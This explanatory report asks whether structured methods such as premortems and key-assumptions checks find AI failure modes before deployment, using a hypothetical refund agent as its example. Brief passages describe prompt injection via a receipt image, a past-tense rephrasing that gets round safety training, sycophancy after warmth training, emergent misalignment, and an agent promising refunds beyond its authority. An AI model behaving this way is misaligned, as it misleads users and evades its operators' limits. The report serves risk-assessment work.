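# Can structured anticipation methods find AI failure modes before deployment?

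## What it means to find a failure mode early, and how success is measured

Structured anticipation methods are set procedures for working out how a system, plan or judgment could fail before it does. Some come from engineering, where analysts examine a design part by part. Others come from project management and from intelligence agencies, which use them to expose weak reasoning. Organisations that build or buy AI systems have started to use these methods, hoping to learn about failures before their customers do. The methods are worthwhile only if experts who use them find more real failures than equally capable experts would find in the same time without them.

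### The basic terms, applied to a refund agent

Suppose an online shop uses an AI agent to handle refunds. The agent is a language model with access to the order database and the payment system. It reads a customer's message, looks up the order, applies the shop's policy, and either refunds up to $200 or passes the case to an employee.

A failure mode is a specific way a system can fail to do what it should, or do what it should not. An AI agent that handles refunds might refund one order twice because the customer opened two chats. It might deny a refund that the policy allows, or obey an instruction that a fraudster typed into the image of a receipt. "The agent makes mistakes" is too vague to count as a failure mode, because nobody could write a test for it.

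A hazard is a state of a system that can lead to harm under some conditions. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) uses a stricter definition from Nancy Leveson, a pioneer of system safety engineering, in which a hazard is a state that will lead to a loss when it coincides with worst-case conditions in the environment. The refund agent is in such a state if it can send money based on a claim it cannot verify. Nothing goes wrong until a dishonest customer arrives. The shop cannot control who arrives, but it can change the system, for instance by requiring a courier's scan before any payment.

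Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, distinguishes hazards from risks, which also take into account probability and severity. She warns that a system can cause harm even when it meets its specification. For example, if a refund policy requires a photograph of damaged goods, an agent that follows the policy exactly will still shut out some blind customers. A search only for departures from the specification would miss this harm.

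Hazard identification is the step of risk assessment that lists what could go wrong, before anyone rates how likely or how bad it is. In practice, these steps overlap. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, observe that most of the established techniques produce information about causes, consequences and safeguards at the same time. For the shop, finding a failure mode early means finding it before the first real customer. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025) instead extracts failure modes from public incident reports, an exercise it compares to a postmortem.

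Red teaming means deliberately trying to make a system fail to learn how it fails. A tester might pose as a customer, insist that a parcel never came, and see how much pressure it takes to get paid. This requires at least a prototype, whereas hazard identification can begin from a sketch. Writers on AI risk disagree about where red teaming belongs. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026) presents it as a standard approach for identifying failure modes in language models, while Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, place it in the later stage of analysing and evaluating risks. A red team can find a failure nobody had thought of or measure how easily a known one occurs.

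The alternative to structured methods is unstructured expert judgment. The shop asks its fraud manager, an engineer and a lawyer what could go wrong, and each thinks about it however they like. This is a strong alternative because an experienced fraud manager already has a mental checklist built from years of scams. *When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment* (2026) used a control condition of this kind, a blank canvas with no predefined structure. Studies that compare a structured method with novices, or with no effort at all, cannot show whether the structure helped.

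### Four jobs that need different methods

Bengio and colleagues list more than twenty practices for identifying and analysing AI risks, including bug bounties and safety cases. With so many to choose from, it is easy to pick a respected method that doesn't suit the task.

Most people think of these methods as ways to generate possible failures. In a premortem, a leader tells the team that its plan has failed and each member writes down why. In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a team applies guide words such as "no", "more" and "late" to each part of a design. Applying "late" to the shop's courier data, for example, might suggest a failure in which the shop refunds a parcel that arrives the next day. In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), the team fills in a table of components, how each can fail and what follows. In systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA), analysts search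 a diagram of who controls what for unsafe commands and missing feedback. The Futures Wheel is used to map the first-, second- and third-order consequences of a change.

A key-assumptions check starts from a conclusion somebody already holds, such as "the agent is safe to launch because an employee reviews large refunds". Analysts list what that conclusion depends on and consider how each item could be false. For example, the employee might approve everything after the first week, or a customer might split one large claim into five small ones.

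A third job is to explain an agent's odd behaviour after it has happened. If refunds double, for example, the cause could be a fraud ring, a broken courier feed or an update to the underlying model. Analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) scores each piece of evidence against several explanations in a table and favours the explanation with the least evidence against it. The useful evidence is diagnostic, meaning it is much more likely under one explanation than under another. Angry emails fit all three explanations, so they don't help to choose between them. A log showing that the extra refunds began within a minute of the model update is diagnostic, because that timing is much more likely if the update caused them.

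Then someone has to decide which failures to test, because the shop may have sixty candidates and only a week of testers' time. FMEA includes a ranking step for this purpose, and a red team can use the output of any method that generates candidate failures to choose its targets.

A method that does one of these jobs well may be useless for another. ACH will rank the three explanations for Tuesday however carelessly they were drawn up. If the true cause is a customer who found the double-payment trick, and that isn't one of the three, ACH will pick a wrong answer. A premortem may turn up that trick in ten minutes, but it can't show whether the trick explains what happened on Tuesday. An experiment on ACH as an aid to explanation therefore provides little evidence about whether structure helps people foresee failures.

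### Where the methods came from

Engineers developed FMEA and HAZOP in the twentieth century for military hardware and chemical plants, and Leveson later built STPA for systems that depend on software. Project management supplied the premortem, which the psychologist Gary Klein presented to business readers in 2007. The intelligence techniques are older than the attacks of September 2001, but those attacks and the mistaken assessments of Iraqi weapons turned them from an option into an official expectation. The 9/11 Commission, in *Foresight—and Hindsight* (2004), called for "routinizing, even bureaucratizing, the exercise of imagination". Congress responded with the U.S. *Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act of 2004*. Histories often credit this law with making structured analytic techniques compulsory, though its provisions on analysis are looser than that. They require a process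 for ensuring that agencies conduct "alternative analysis", also known as red-team analysis, "as appropriate", and an official to check that finished reports meet standards of proper tradecraft. They do not name the techniques. (Red-team analysis here means challenging a report's conclusions, and has nothing to do with attacking software.)

In *A Tradecraft Primer*, the CIA offers analysts a set of techniques for coping with incomplete information and "the inherent limitations of the human mind". Artner, Girven and Bruce interviewed managers and analysts for *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community*, a 2016 study for the research institute RAND. They found no agency that routinely measured how the techniques affected the quality of analysis, and the few experiments they could cite had mixed results. The wide use of these methods in government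 is therefore weak evidence that they work.

Machine learning researchers raised the same worry about imagination in 2020, after NeurIPS, one of the field's main conferences, began asking authors for a statement of possible misuse and "the consequences of failure". For *Overcoming Failures of Imagination in AI Infused System Development and Deployment*, Boyarskaya, Olteanu and Crawford (2020) read preprints of 35 accepted papers. Some authors counted only war or mass disaster as harm. Others passed responsibility to later engineers and users, or implied that theoretical work had no consequences to discuss. Boyarskaya and colleagues took their diagnosis from the science-fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke, who in 1962 wrote that forecasts can go wrong through a "failure of imagination", when the forecaster's picture of the future is too limited to include what happens.

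They doubted that checklists would fix this, since a general checklist ignores differences between systems and can itself narrow what people think to consider. They instead proposed prompts about who stands to lose (including people who never use the system), how people interact with it, and under what circumstances harm occurs. For the refund agent, the first prompt might lead people to consider couriers, whom dishonest customers accuse of theft to get refunds.

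The diagnosis is plausible, but Boyarskaya and colleagues did not test the remedy, and researchers may have left harms out because they want their papers to look good. The reviewers themselves said that some of the statements read like a sales pitch. If that is why harms are missing, a better procedure for imagining them will not add many to the statements. Boyarskaya and colleagues also quote a deeper objection from David Collingridge, who argued in the early 1980s that nobody can predict a technology's social consequences early in its life, and that by the time they are visible, change has become expensive.

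### What studies measure

The simplest measure is the number of items a group lists. Counting is easy and objective, but it rewards padding. Some researchers also ask judges to rate each item, for example for plausibility, severity or novelty. Ratings filter out nonsense, but judges share the field's blind spots, and a failure that strikes everyone as far-fetched will score badly whether or not it is real. A related measure is breadth. Artner and colleagues found that intelligence papers using structured techniques covered a wider range of outcomes than papers that did not. Their sample was small, though, and a wider range can still miss the right outcome.

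Other studies measure confidence, usually by asking participants before and after the exercise how sure they are that a plan will succeed. A drop in confidence is an improvement only if participants were overconfident beforehand. For example, the shop's managers could lose confidence in a sound agent without learning any of the ways it fails.

Recall and precision are the measures closest to what the shop wants to know. Recall is the share of real failure modes that a method finds. Precision is the share of the failure modes it lists that turn out to be real.

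Recall = real failure modes on the list ÷ all real failure modes

Precision = real failure modes on the list ÷ all entries on the list

Suppose the refund agent has ten real failure modes, and two teams try to list them. The first team hands in twenty entries. Four describe different real failures, four repeat those failures in other words, and twelve describe things the agent cannot do, such as changing prices on a website it can't access. The second team hands in eight entries, six of which describe different real failures.

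| | First team | Second team |
|---|---|---|
| Entries on the list | 20 | 8 |
| Different real failure modes found, out of 10 | 4 | 6 |
| Recall | 4 ÷ 10 = 40% | 6 ÷ 10 = 60% |
| Precision | 4 ÷ 20 = 20% | 6 ÷ 8 = 75% |

The longer list has the lower recall, so a study that only counted entries would have ranked the wrong team first. Repeated entries can distort the result further. If a scorer counted repeats and credited the first team with eight correct entries, its reported recall would be 80%. *HomeSafeBench* (2025), a test of how well AI models spot dangers in a home, prevents this by matching each reported hazard to at most one true hazard and counting each true hazard only once.

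Unweighted recall treats all failures as equal. A method that finds six ways of overpaying by $10 scores higher than one that finds only a leak of the whole customer database, even though the leak is much worse. Studies can weight failures by severity, but they then need judges again to rate it.

The last measure is the effect on decisions, meaning whether anybody changed the design, added a test or postponed the launch. Recall can be high while this effect is small, as the record of September 2001 shows. According to the 9/11 Commission, analysts at the Federal Aviation Administration wrote in August 1999 that Bin Ladin's followers might attempt a "suicide hijacking operation", but judged it unlikely because it would leave no opportunity to bargain for prisoners. Military planners considered an exercise in which a hijacked airliner hit the Pentagon, but dropped the idea as too unrealistic.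 Because the failure had already been identified, a procedure for generating more scenarios would have added little, but one that made the analysts question their assumption about bargaining might have helped.

### Why AI is a hard case

Engineers usually begin a hazard analysis by writing down what the system is for. This is hard for general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide variety of tasks. Khlaaf argues that without defined operating conditions, such models have too many possible applications for their risks to be tractable to assess, and proposes that developers specify the conditions under which a system should work. The refund shop can do this because it knows its languages, products and payment limit, although customers can still type anything and the underlying model has learned about far more than refunds. Anticipation should therefore work better for a narrow product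 than for the model inside it, and evidence from the product may not apply to the model.

AI systems also behave in ways that nobody designed. Bengio and colleagues report a study in which developers further trained language models to sound warm. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing a user's false beliefs, while their scores on standard tests stayed about the same. A shop that wanted a friendlier refund agent could end up with one that accepts customers' false claims of lost parcels. A table of components would have no obvious row for this failure, because no component has broken.

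Emergent misalignment is a more extreme example. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) uses the term for broad but uneven misbehaviour that follows fine-tuning on a narrow task, which in an early demonstration was code with security flaws. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites a replication attempt that found consistent misalignment in only 2 of 12 models with downloadable weights. An expert who listed this failure for all twelve models would have raised a false alarm for most of them, but leaving it off the list would have missed the models that did develop it.

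The biggest problem for research is that nobody has a complete list of an AI system's true failures, which is the denominator for calculating recall. Testing cannot supply that list. Bengio and colleagues note that testing before deployment cannot anticipate every failure mode, and that rephrasing a harmful request in the past tense has been enough to get round a model's safety training. Incident databases help somewhat, but many of them depend on voluntary reports, which Ziosi and colleagues point out may favour the events that drew the most public attention over the most likely or most severe ones.

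Even sorting the incidents introduces errors. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026) compared an expert ranking of security risks with a large collection of incidents that an automatic classifier had sorted into categories. In two categories, 93% of the incidents belonged there, but in the category for weaknesses in the stored text representations that many AI systems search, 13% did.

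Some studies handle an incomplete list by grading wrong answers leniently. *RECALL-MM* (2025) describes a test in which a language model predicts which of ten hazard categories apply to a consumer product. The records give only one hazard per product, so a prediction counts as correct if it includes that one, whatever else it contains. A model that predicted all ten categories for every product would get a perfect score.

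Strict scoring can instead count real failures as false alarms. Suppose the second team's two apparent errors turn out to be real failures a month after launch. The agent then has twelve known failure modes, and the team's precision rises from 75% to 100% and its recall from 60% to 67%. If there are eight more failures that neither team found, its true recall is only 40%. The comparison between the teams is more reliable than either score, because failures that both missed lower the two recalls in the same proportion. With eight failures found against four, the second team's recall is twice the other's whether the total is twelve or twenty. A fair comparison between a structured method and unaided experts therefore doesn't need a complete list of failures, provided that someone checks every entry from both sides. To measure absolute recall, researchers have to plant failures of their own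 in a system, or estimate how many everyone missed from the overlap between independent lists.

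## Premortems: assuming the system has already failed

The premortem is one of the easiest structured methods to try. It takes an hour or two, requires no diagrams, and can begin before anyone has built the system. Gary Klein devised it as an alternative to the usual critique meeting. The leader asks the group to assume the plan has already failed and say what went wrong, rather than what might go wrong. Supporters believe this small change of wording helps people see failures they would otherwise miss. They often cite a statistic, but the study it comes from did not check whether the failures people listed were real, and most later experiments measured confidence.

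### Klein's procedure

In a premortem, as Klein (2007) describes it in *Performing a Project Premortem*, the leader briefs the team on the plan and then tells them that the project has failed spectacularly. Team members spend a few minutes independently writing down every reason they can think of, especially those they would normally keep to themselves for fear of seeming impolitic. The leader then asks each person in turn, starting with the project manager, to read out one reason that nobody has given yet, until the group has recorded them all. After the session, the project manager reviews the list for ways to strengthen the plan.

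Practitioners present the imagined failure in different ways. The Energy Facility Contractors Group (EFCOG), whose members run sites for the U.S. Department of Energy, published a guide in 2017, *Use of Premortem Technique in Risk Identification*. In the guide, the facilitator describes lawsuits, dismissals and a disaster so bad that former teammates avoid each other's eyes in the street. McDermott (2023), who learned the method from Klein and works at the research organisation MITRE, prefers to use an imaginary crystal ball that shows the failure but not its cause.

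McDermott gives people two minutes to write. EFCOG allows up to 20, forbids talking, and suggests moving on when less than a fifth of the team is still writing. Both add a step where the team proposes remedies. EFCOG recommends inviting a "wild card", an experienced person from outside the project. McDermott tells facilitators to push for more specific answers than "budget, time, or management".

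### What might make it work

Participants in a premortem treat failure as certain, have permission to criticise, and write before they talk. An organisation could adopt any one of these practices without the others, so it matters which of them helps.

Assuming a failure has already happened could help by keeping people from dismissing it as unlikely. An engineer asked whether the refund agent could overpay can say "probably not" and stop thinking, but one told to assume it has already overpaid by $80,000 has to explain how. Given the same kind of assumption, the aviation analysts who dismissed a suicide hijacking in 1999 would have had to ask what hijackers might want besides a chance to bargain.

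In a class that Klein taught in 2022, McDermott saw the value of giving people permission to criticize. Klein gave the audience time to read the agenda and asked for questions or comments, but nobody spoke. When he then asked who had silently questioned the agenda, hands shot up. People had noticed several problems with it. Klein describes a similar case from a project to give military planners new algorithms. A team member who had said nothing at a long kickoff meeting used the premortem to point out that one algorithm would take hours to run on some of the laptops in the field. The developers already had a faster version but had been reluctant to mention it.

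In that case the premortem collected knowledge that people in the room already had, which is useful but limits what the method can find. A team whose junior members already speak freely gains less from being given permission to do so. Permission also will not reveal a failure that nobody present knows about. The shop's managers could speak candidly and still not suspect the side effects of training an agent to sound warmer.

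Independent writing has a separate rationale. EFCOG argues that the most vocal people dominate ordinary brainstorming while others follow them, and that silence keeps the quieter members thinking for themselves. Research on group brainstorming gives this idea some support, but any benefit doesn't depend on imagining failure, since a team could also write silently in answer to "what could go wrong?"

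### The 30% claim

Klein's article cites one paper, published in 1989 by Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington. They studied prospective hindsight, which means imagining that an event has already occurred and explaining why it happened. According to Klein, they found that it "increases the ability to correctly identify reasons for future outcomes by 30%".

Jason Collins, in a chapter called *The premortem*, points out that the research doesn't support the word "correctly" in Klein's sentence. Mitchell and colleagues found that people gave about 30% more reasons. They did not assess the quality of those reasons.

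The difference matters because, if prospective hindsight raises a team's list from ten reasons to thirteen, the three additions could be real failures that the team had missed, or padding that adds nothing to its recall.

A premortem presents the failure as both certain and past, and either feature could produce the extra reasons. Collins describes it as an effect of certainty, with people giving more reasons for an event that had definitely happened than for one that was uncertain. His summary gives no separate figure for the shift in time, so certainty is the likelier explanation but not a proven one. If it is right, a leader doesn't need to set the failure in the past. "This agent is going to fail next spring, so tell me why" should work about as well, while "imagine that it may have failed" would lose the benefit.

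Since 2007, the original finding, which was about how much people write, has been further misreported as a gain in predictive ability. EFCOG's guide says studies found an increase of up to 30% in the ability to identify risks. A health study, *Multi-method approaches to develop and refine a tobacco cessation workflow*, credits prospective hindsight with a 30% gain in "the accuracy of identifying future outcomes".

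### Experiments on confidence

In 2010 Veinott, Klein and Wiggins asked 178 university students to assess a lockdown plan for an H1N1 influenza outbreak. The researchers compared five conditions, including a premortem, a list of pros and cons, and a list of cons only. *The premortem* reports that confidence in the plan fell about twice as far with the premortem as with either list. The cons-only list is the most informative comparison, because those students were also looking only for faults. The larger drop in the premortem group suggests that assuming failure does more than turn people's attention to weaknesses.

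The students then proposed solutions, and confidence rose most in the premortem group. Their solutions may have improved the plan, or writing them down may only have been reassuring. Nobody carried out the plan, so the experiment cannot show which explanation is right.

*Premortem* (Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott, 2020) tested whether it matters that the imagined outcome is bad. In the study, 53 students read an email that announced a possible security breach and gave them five days to change their passwords or lose access to the university's network. The premortem group imagined that the plan had failed completely and explained why, a second group imagined that it had succeeded, and a control group did an unrelated task. Confidence fell more in the premortem group than in the other two, a large effect (0.81 standard deviations). Imagining success made no significant difference compared with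 the control task, so vividly picturing a definite future is not enough to lower confidence.

Keysor and colleagues also compared students who did a premortem alone with students who did one in a group, and found no significant difference in confidence. With 43 participants, the experiment could have missed anything short of a large effect. They left the reasons and solutions that people produce to later studies, but an organisation would need to know about these before deciding whether to call a meeting or send round a form.

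Gandhi, Duke and Schweitzer raise a problem based on a much larger set of studies. *Problems with Premortems* reports three preregistered studies and a pilot, with 2,345 participants in total. In preregistered studies, researchers publish their analysis plan before they see the data, so they can't choose the most flattering result afterwards.

| What participants predicted or aimed for | Participants |
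|---|---|
| Results of NBA basketball playoffs | 937 |
| Results in fantasy football | 708 |
| Progress towards a health goal | 615 |
| Number of anagrams solved (pilot) | 85 |

Participants set a prediction or goal and later had a chance to improve their results, for example by doing research or changing a prediction. In between, some imagined a bad outcome, as in a premortem, and listed at least two reasons for it. Others did the same for a good outcome, which the researchers call a "preparade", or for an outcome that could be either good or bad. The rest skipped this step.

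The premortem reduced confidence, especially compared with the preparade. But it also made people more likely to blame causes outside their control, such as the weather or bad luck, instead of their own skill or effort. People who did the premortem were no more likely than other participants to do anything to improve their results.

These participants worked alone, on outcomes that mattered mainly to themselves. They had no colleagues to contradict them and no boss to hide doubts from, so Gandhi and colleagues tested imagining a failure without the group process of a premortem. A product team may behave differently. Still, a facilitator should expect the engineer who built a refund agent to blame dishonest customers or the company that supplies the model, since the engineer has an obvious motive to do so.

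A story that blames outsiders can still be useful, since dishonest customers do exist, but it gives the shop nothing to fix if it ends there. The facilitator can ask what in the system let the outside event do damage, which turns a complaint about customers into a description of a hazard. McDermott's closing question, "What can I do to reduce chance of a fiasco?", also prompts people to look for what they can change.

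### The experiment that looked for real failures

The best evidence that premortems find failures comes from Gallop, Willy and Bischoff (2016). They recruited 101 experienced programme managers and engineers and randomly assigned them to teams of four to six. Each team trained in either brainstorming or the premortem. All the teams then had 45 minutes to study the same plan, identify risks and recommend changes. The plan was to add a proximity fuse to a torpedo that had previously exploded only on contact.

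A panel of senior faculty rated the results without knowing which technique each team had used. A risk counted as a "quality risk" if it scored above 70 for both creativity and plausibility, and a change to the plan counted if it scored above 70 for both creativity and usefulness. According to *The premortem*, the premortem teams identified significantly more quality risks and proposed more effective changes.

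The plan came from a historical case, so the researchers also knew which hard-to-predict failures, or "black swans", had occurred. The premortem teams were better at finding them. This is close to a measurement of recall, although it covers only the surprises from one project. Raters have much less room to reward a clever story that would never happen when they are matching a list against real events.

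The experiment was small. It had 101 people in teams of four to six, which makes 17 to 25 teams, so it compared roughly ten teams with ten others. The abstract of Gallop's dissertation on the same research, *How to Catch a Black Swan*, describes the premortem as superior "in three of the hypothesis tests", which implies that it wasn't superior in the rest, but the abstract doesn't list those. They might concern teamwork, which the study measured in two ways. Observers counted how often members offered new ideas, built on each other's, gave different perspectives or criticised, and participants rated their own collaboration. If so, the premortem could produce better lists without visibly better discussions, which would weaken the explanation that it works by freeing people to disagree.

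The comparison with brainstorming is also a problem, because brainstorming is a group technique with known flaws and isn't the same as three experts each thinking however they like. If the brainstorming teams talked from the start while the premortem teams wrote first, the writing may explain some of the premortem's advantage. An experiment could settle this by having both groups write silently and telling only one that the project had failed.

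The experiment is probably more relevant to the shop's refund agent than the student studies are, because it involved professionals and a change to a working system. But a premortem can draw only on what its participants know. The engineers knew a good deal about how fuses and torpedoes fail, and fewer people know as much about how a language model's behaviour changes after training.

### Premortems in real projects

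Savannah River, a nuclear site in South Carolina, began using premortems shortly after Klein's article appeared. EFCOG reviewed 39 of them, held over almost eight years, which listed 1,232 risks in total. Each listed between 11 and 60 risks, with an average of 32. A session took about three hours, including time to work out responses.

Many of these projects later went through a second review, in which staff divided the work into activities such as design, permits and construction, and looked for further risks in each. The project registers eventually listed 425 risks, 313 of them (74%) from the premortems. The proportions of serious and minor risks were about the same in the premortems and the later reviews, so the premortems did not just turn up trivial risks.

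EFCOG concluded that premortems elicit risks "far more efficiently than other techniques", but the data can't support this because no projects used another technique first. The first method used will find the obvious risks, and the later review can add only those it missed. Ordinary meetings at Savannah River, of the same length and with the same people, might also have supplied 74% or more of the register.

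The 74% figure is the premortem's share of the risks that anyone at the site thought of, so it doesn't measure recall. The review did not check which of those risks came true or what unforeseen problems occurred. To find out whether the premortem helped, the site would have had to choose at random which projects began with one, then track what went wrong in all of them. The record does show that busy engineers will keep using the method for years and that it reliably produces a list of risks. It also shows that the premortem shouldn't be the only way to look for risks, since the other 112 were identified outside it.

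Bettin, Steelman and colleagues (2022), in *Identifying and Addressing Risks in the Early Design of a Sociotechnical System*, report a smaller case that is more like an AI product launch. Their team of six was designing a service that lends tablets to rural people with little computer experience and connects them by video to a human tutor. They held two premortems back to back, one about the tutoring session and one about borrowing and returning the tablet. Members spent two minutes writing down reasons for the imagined failure, then shared them one at a time while others raised a hand if they had written the same thing. The whole exercise took about an hour and a half.

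The team listed 17 failures for the session and 13 for the loan. Some were technical, such as a dropped connection or a tablet in the middle of an update. Others came from ordinary life: a borrower posts the tablet through the library's returns slot and it gets crushed, or a librarian makes the device sound difficult to use. The librarian story led the team to notice that every librarian they had worked with so far was an enthusiast, and that they would have to design for people who weren't.

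Of the 33 solutions the team proposed, 15 were new to all its members. This is encouraging, but the study had no comparison group, and an hour and a half of any focused discussion might also have produced new ideas. Bettin and colleagues warn that a premortem "does not provide guarantees of completeness" and recommend it as a complement to more deliberate methods when the stakes are high. They also suggest combining individual brainstorming with an existing list of risks.

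### Asking a language model to foresee failure

Developers have begun to give AI agents similar instructions. *SIMMER* (2026), a benchmark for hidden failures in plans that language models write, includes a prompt called "counterfactual foresight", which adds structured checks for the model to make before it writes its plan. On 100 tasks with GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model that newer ones have since overtaken, the prompt reduced failures by an average of 1.48 per plan (95% confidence interval 1.02 to 1.97). Irreversible failures fell by 0.18 per plan, from an average of 0.55 with the ordinary prompt.

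This experiment tested a method related to the premortem, not the premortem itself. The ordinary prompt didn't include the checks, so the experiment shows that looking for failures in this structured way works better than letting the model plan as usual. It can't show whether the structure works better than simply asking the model to think about what could go wrong.

*PreFlect* (2026) describes agents that criticise their own plans before acting, and warns that this criticism can become "unreliable or overly speculative" without guidance. To provide that guidance, the researchers let an agent attempt each task three times, select the tasks on which it both succeeded and failed, and have a language model work out what went wrong in the planning. The agent then uses these error patterns when it criticises its next plan. A human team could use complaints about an earlier chatbot in a similar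 way. It would be wise to read them after the silent writing, so that the same few incidents don't shape everyone's list.

*Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?* (Reber, Reber and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason for caution about asking a model to predict its own weak points. The study used forecasts of 59 college basketball games and 15 events from the forecasting site Metaculus. A model first predicted which factual questions repeated forecasts of the same event would disagree on. The researchers then generated many forecasts and extracted the questions on which those forecasts actually disagreed.

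The predicted questions overlapped with the actual ones less than randomly shuffled lists would have. On the Metaculus events, this might be because the model making the predictions saw only the question text, while the forecasts drew on web searches. But for the basketball games, the model had read all the scouting reports that the forecasts drew on.

If a model is this poor at foreseeing where its own reasoning will vary, the shop should treat the model's account of how it will mishandle refunds only as suggestions. This inference is indirect, because the models weren't doing a premortem and disagreements between forecasts aren't failure modes. The shop would get better evidence by giving the agent the same claim thirty times and comparing its decisions.

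### A premortem for the refund agent

Klein has criticized how others use his method in *Rendering a Powerful Tool Flaccid: The Misuse of Premortems on Wall Street*, a paper he wrote with two finance professors, Paul Sonkin and Paul Johnson. The three also discussed when the technique falls short in *Conducting Pre-Mortem Analysis*, an episode of the podcast Capital Allocators. According to Klein's 2007 article, a meeting in which the leader asks what might go wrong is an ordinary critique, not a premortem.

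Suppose the online shop holds its premortem two months before launch. The product manager, the fraud manager, an engineer, a lawyer and the head of customer service attend, along with a warehouse supervisor as the wild card. The product manager briefs them on the agent and its $200 limit.

Then the facilitator announces the failure. "It is six months after launch. We have switched the agent off, and the finance director is explaining to the board where the money went." The team writes in silence for ten minutes.

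One person's list begins with "the AI hallucinated", which is too vague to test, so the facilitator asks what the agent told the customer and what happened next. After the round of sharing, the wall holds these eight stories:

| What went wrong | Can the shop test it before launch? |
|---|---|
| The payment system sent a $120 refund, but its confirmation timed out. The agent tried twice more, and the customer received $360. | Yes. Delay the confirmation in a copy of the payment system and count the refunds. |
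| A database update changed prices from dollars to cents. The agent refunded $180 for a $1.80 pack of stickers, which was within its limit. | Yes. Give the agent an order in the new format and see whether it stops. |
| The Christmas returns policy stayed in the agent's files, and it accepted late returns until May. | Yes. Leave both policies in the files and submit claims that only the old one allows. |
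| The agent rejected valid claims more often when customers wrote in Spanish. | Yes. Submit the same 100 claims in English and Spanish and compare the decisions. |
| The agent told a customer that a $450 refund was approved, when it could only pass the case on. The shop felt obliged to pay. | Yes. Request large refunds in many ways and search the replies for promises. |
| Cases over $200 went to an inbox that two departments each thought the other was reading. | Partly. A dummy case shows whether anyone replies this week, but not whether they will in December. |
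| Someone posted a message online that reliably produced refunds, and hundreds of strangers copied it over a weekend. | Partly. Testers can check that payments stop at a daily limit, but they can't try every possible message. |
| The fraud manager left, nobody took over the weekly check of refunds, and the losses went unnoticed for three months. | No. The shop can appoint a deputy and set up an automatic alert. |

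Several of these stories would probably have come up without a premortem. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) lists ways that AI systems fail, including timeouts, changes to data formats, changes in the documents a system searches, and unclear procedures for passing on a case. An engineer working alone with that list could have written the payment, price, policy and inbox stories.

The fraud manager's departure is different, because imagining it requires knowing how much of the shop's protection depends on one person. In a similar example from Klein, an executive at a very large company suggested that a billion-dollar environmental project had "failed" because interest faded when the chief executive retired. People rarely say such things in a planning meeting, particularly when the person concerned is in the room. If premortems find failures that checklists and lone experts miss,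 they seem most likely to be failures of this kind.

Two of the stories blame outsiders, namely whoever updated the database and the strangers who copied the message. The facilitator asks what the shop could have changed, and the team adds two causes within the shop's control: the agent never compared a refund with the price the customer had paid, and nobody had set a limit on total payments per day.

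The team should then treat the table as a list of possible failures to check. The engineer may find that the payment system already refuses to refund an order twice, in which case the first story is a false alarm. Show-of-hands counts, which Bettin and colleagues used, measure how many people thought of a failure, not how likely it is. A story that only the warehouse supervisor wrote may describe a rare failure, or one that only a warehouse supervisor would know about.

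The shop can also hold a premortem on the decision to do nothing. ShadowBox Training's *The Power of Pre-mortems*, a course that Klein teaches, includes a "Double-Barreled" version that weighs the risks of a plan against those of inaction. If customers currently wait nine days for an overworked employee to answer, a year without the agent will also have risks, and a team that has just spent an hour imagining how the agent could fail may forget them.

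The shop still doesn't know whether the premortem was worth the time. To find out, it could give a second group with similar experience the same briefing and ten minutes of silence, but ask them only what could go wrong. Testers who don't know which group wrote which entry would then check every entry on both lists. The difference in the number of real failures found would show how much it helped to imagine that the system had already failed, at least for this agent and these twelve people.

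## Checking assumptions and appointing a critic

A premortem starts from an imagined failure and works back to its causes, while a key-assumptions check starts from the reasons people give for expecting success. A false assumption behind "this agent is safe to launch" usually points to a failure mode, so the check could find failures that nobody had set out to imagine. There is almost no direct evidence on whether it does. Researchers have done far more work on the related practice of assigning someone to argue against the plan.

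### The check, step by step

The 2009 edition of the CIA's primer sets out four steps. Analysts write down their current conclusion where everyone can see it. They list the premises, stated and unstated, that must hold for the conclusion to be valid. They ask why each premise must be true and whether it would stay true under all conditions. Finally, they keep only the premises essential to the conclusion and consider what events or information would undermine them.

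Suppose the online shop has concluded that its refund agent cannot lose more than a few thousand dollars a month. One assumption behind this is that customers will keep making about 400 claims a month. When the team checks this assumption, it finds that the figure comes from a period when customers waited nine days for an answer, and many with small complaints probably never bothered to write. An agent that pays within a minute may attract three times as many claims. The team has now found a failure mode in which every refund is within the agent's limit but the total is ruinous. It can watch for this failure by tracking the number of claims per thousand orders.

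Some versions add a sorting step. According to IrregularChat Wiki's *Structured Analytic Techniques (SATs)*, the version Beebe and Pherson published in 2015 has a group that includes outsiders label each assumption as supported, uncertain or unsupported. The shop can then focus on the uncertain and unsupported assumptions.

The CIA illustrates the check with the sniper attacks around Washington in October 2002. Early theories held that the sniper was a white man with military training, acting alone and driving a white van. The killers turned out to be two Black males, one of them 17 years old, in a blue Chevrolet. A key-assumptions check in the first week could not have told the police any of this. It could have shown them how little evidence they had for the van, and that by looking mainly for vans they were taking a risk. (The CIA picked the case after the arrests, when anyone could see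 which assumptions to question.)

Assumption-based planning, which James Dewar and colleagues at RAND developed for the U.S. Army around 1990, is a close variant that gives more guidance on what to do after identifying the assumptions. An assumption is "load-bearing" if planners would have to change the plan significantly if it were false, and "vulnerable" if some plausible event could make it false within the period the plan covers. To keep the list short, planners concentrate on assumptions that are both. For each, they choose a signpost, an event that would show the assumption weakening. They also look for shaping actions, which make the assumption more likely to hold, and hedging actions, which prepare for its failure.

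The shop assumes, for instance, that the company supplying its language model will not change the model without warning. The version number in the agent's logs could be the signpost for this assumption. A contract that fixes the version would be a shaping action, and keeping two employees in practice at handling refunds would be a hedge. A premortem story about a bad update might lead to the same precautions, but a team using Dewar's method has to look for them.

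### Popular and almost untested

The key-assumptions check is among the most widely used structured techniques in U.S. intelligence, but no well-known experiment has compared how many false assumptions similar groups of analysts find with and without it. Its recall and precision are therefore unknown, both for intelligence questions and for AI systems.

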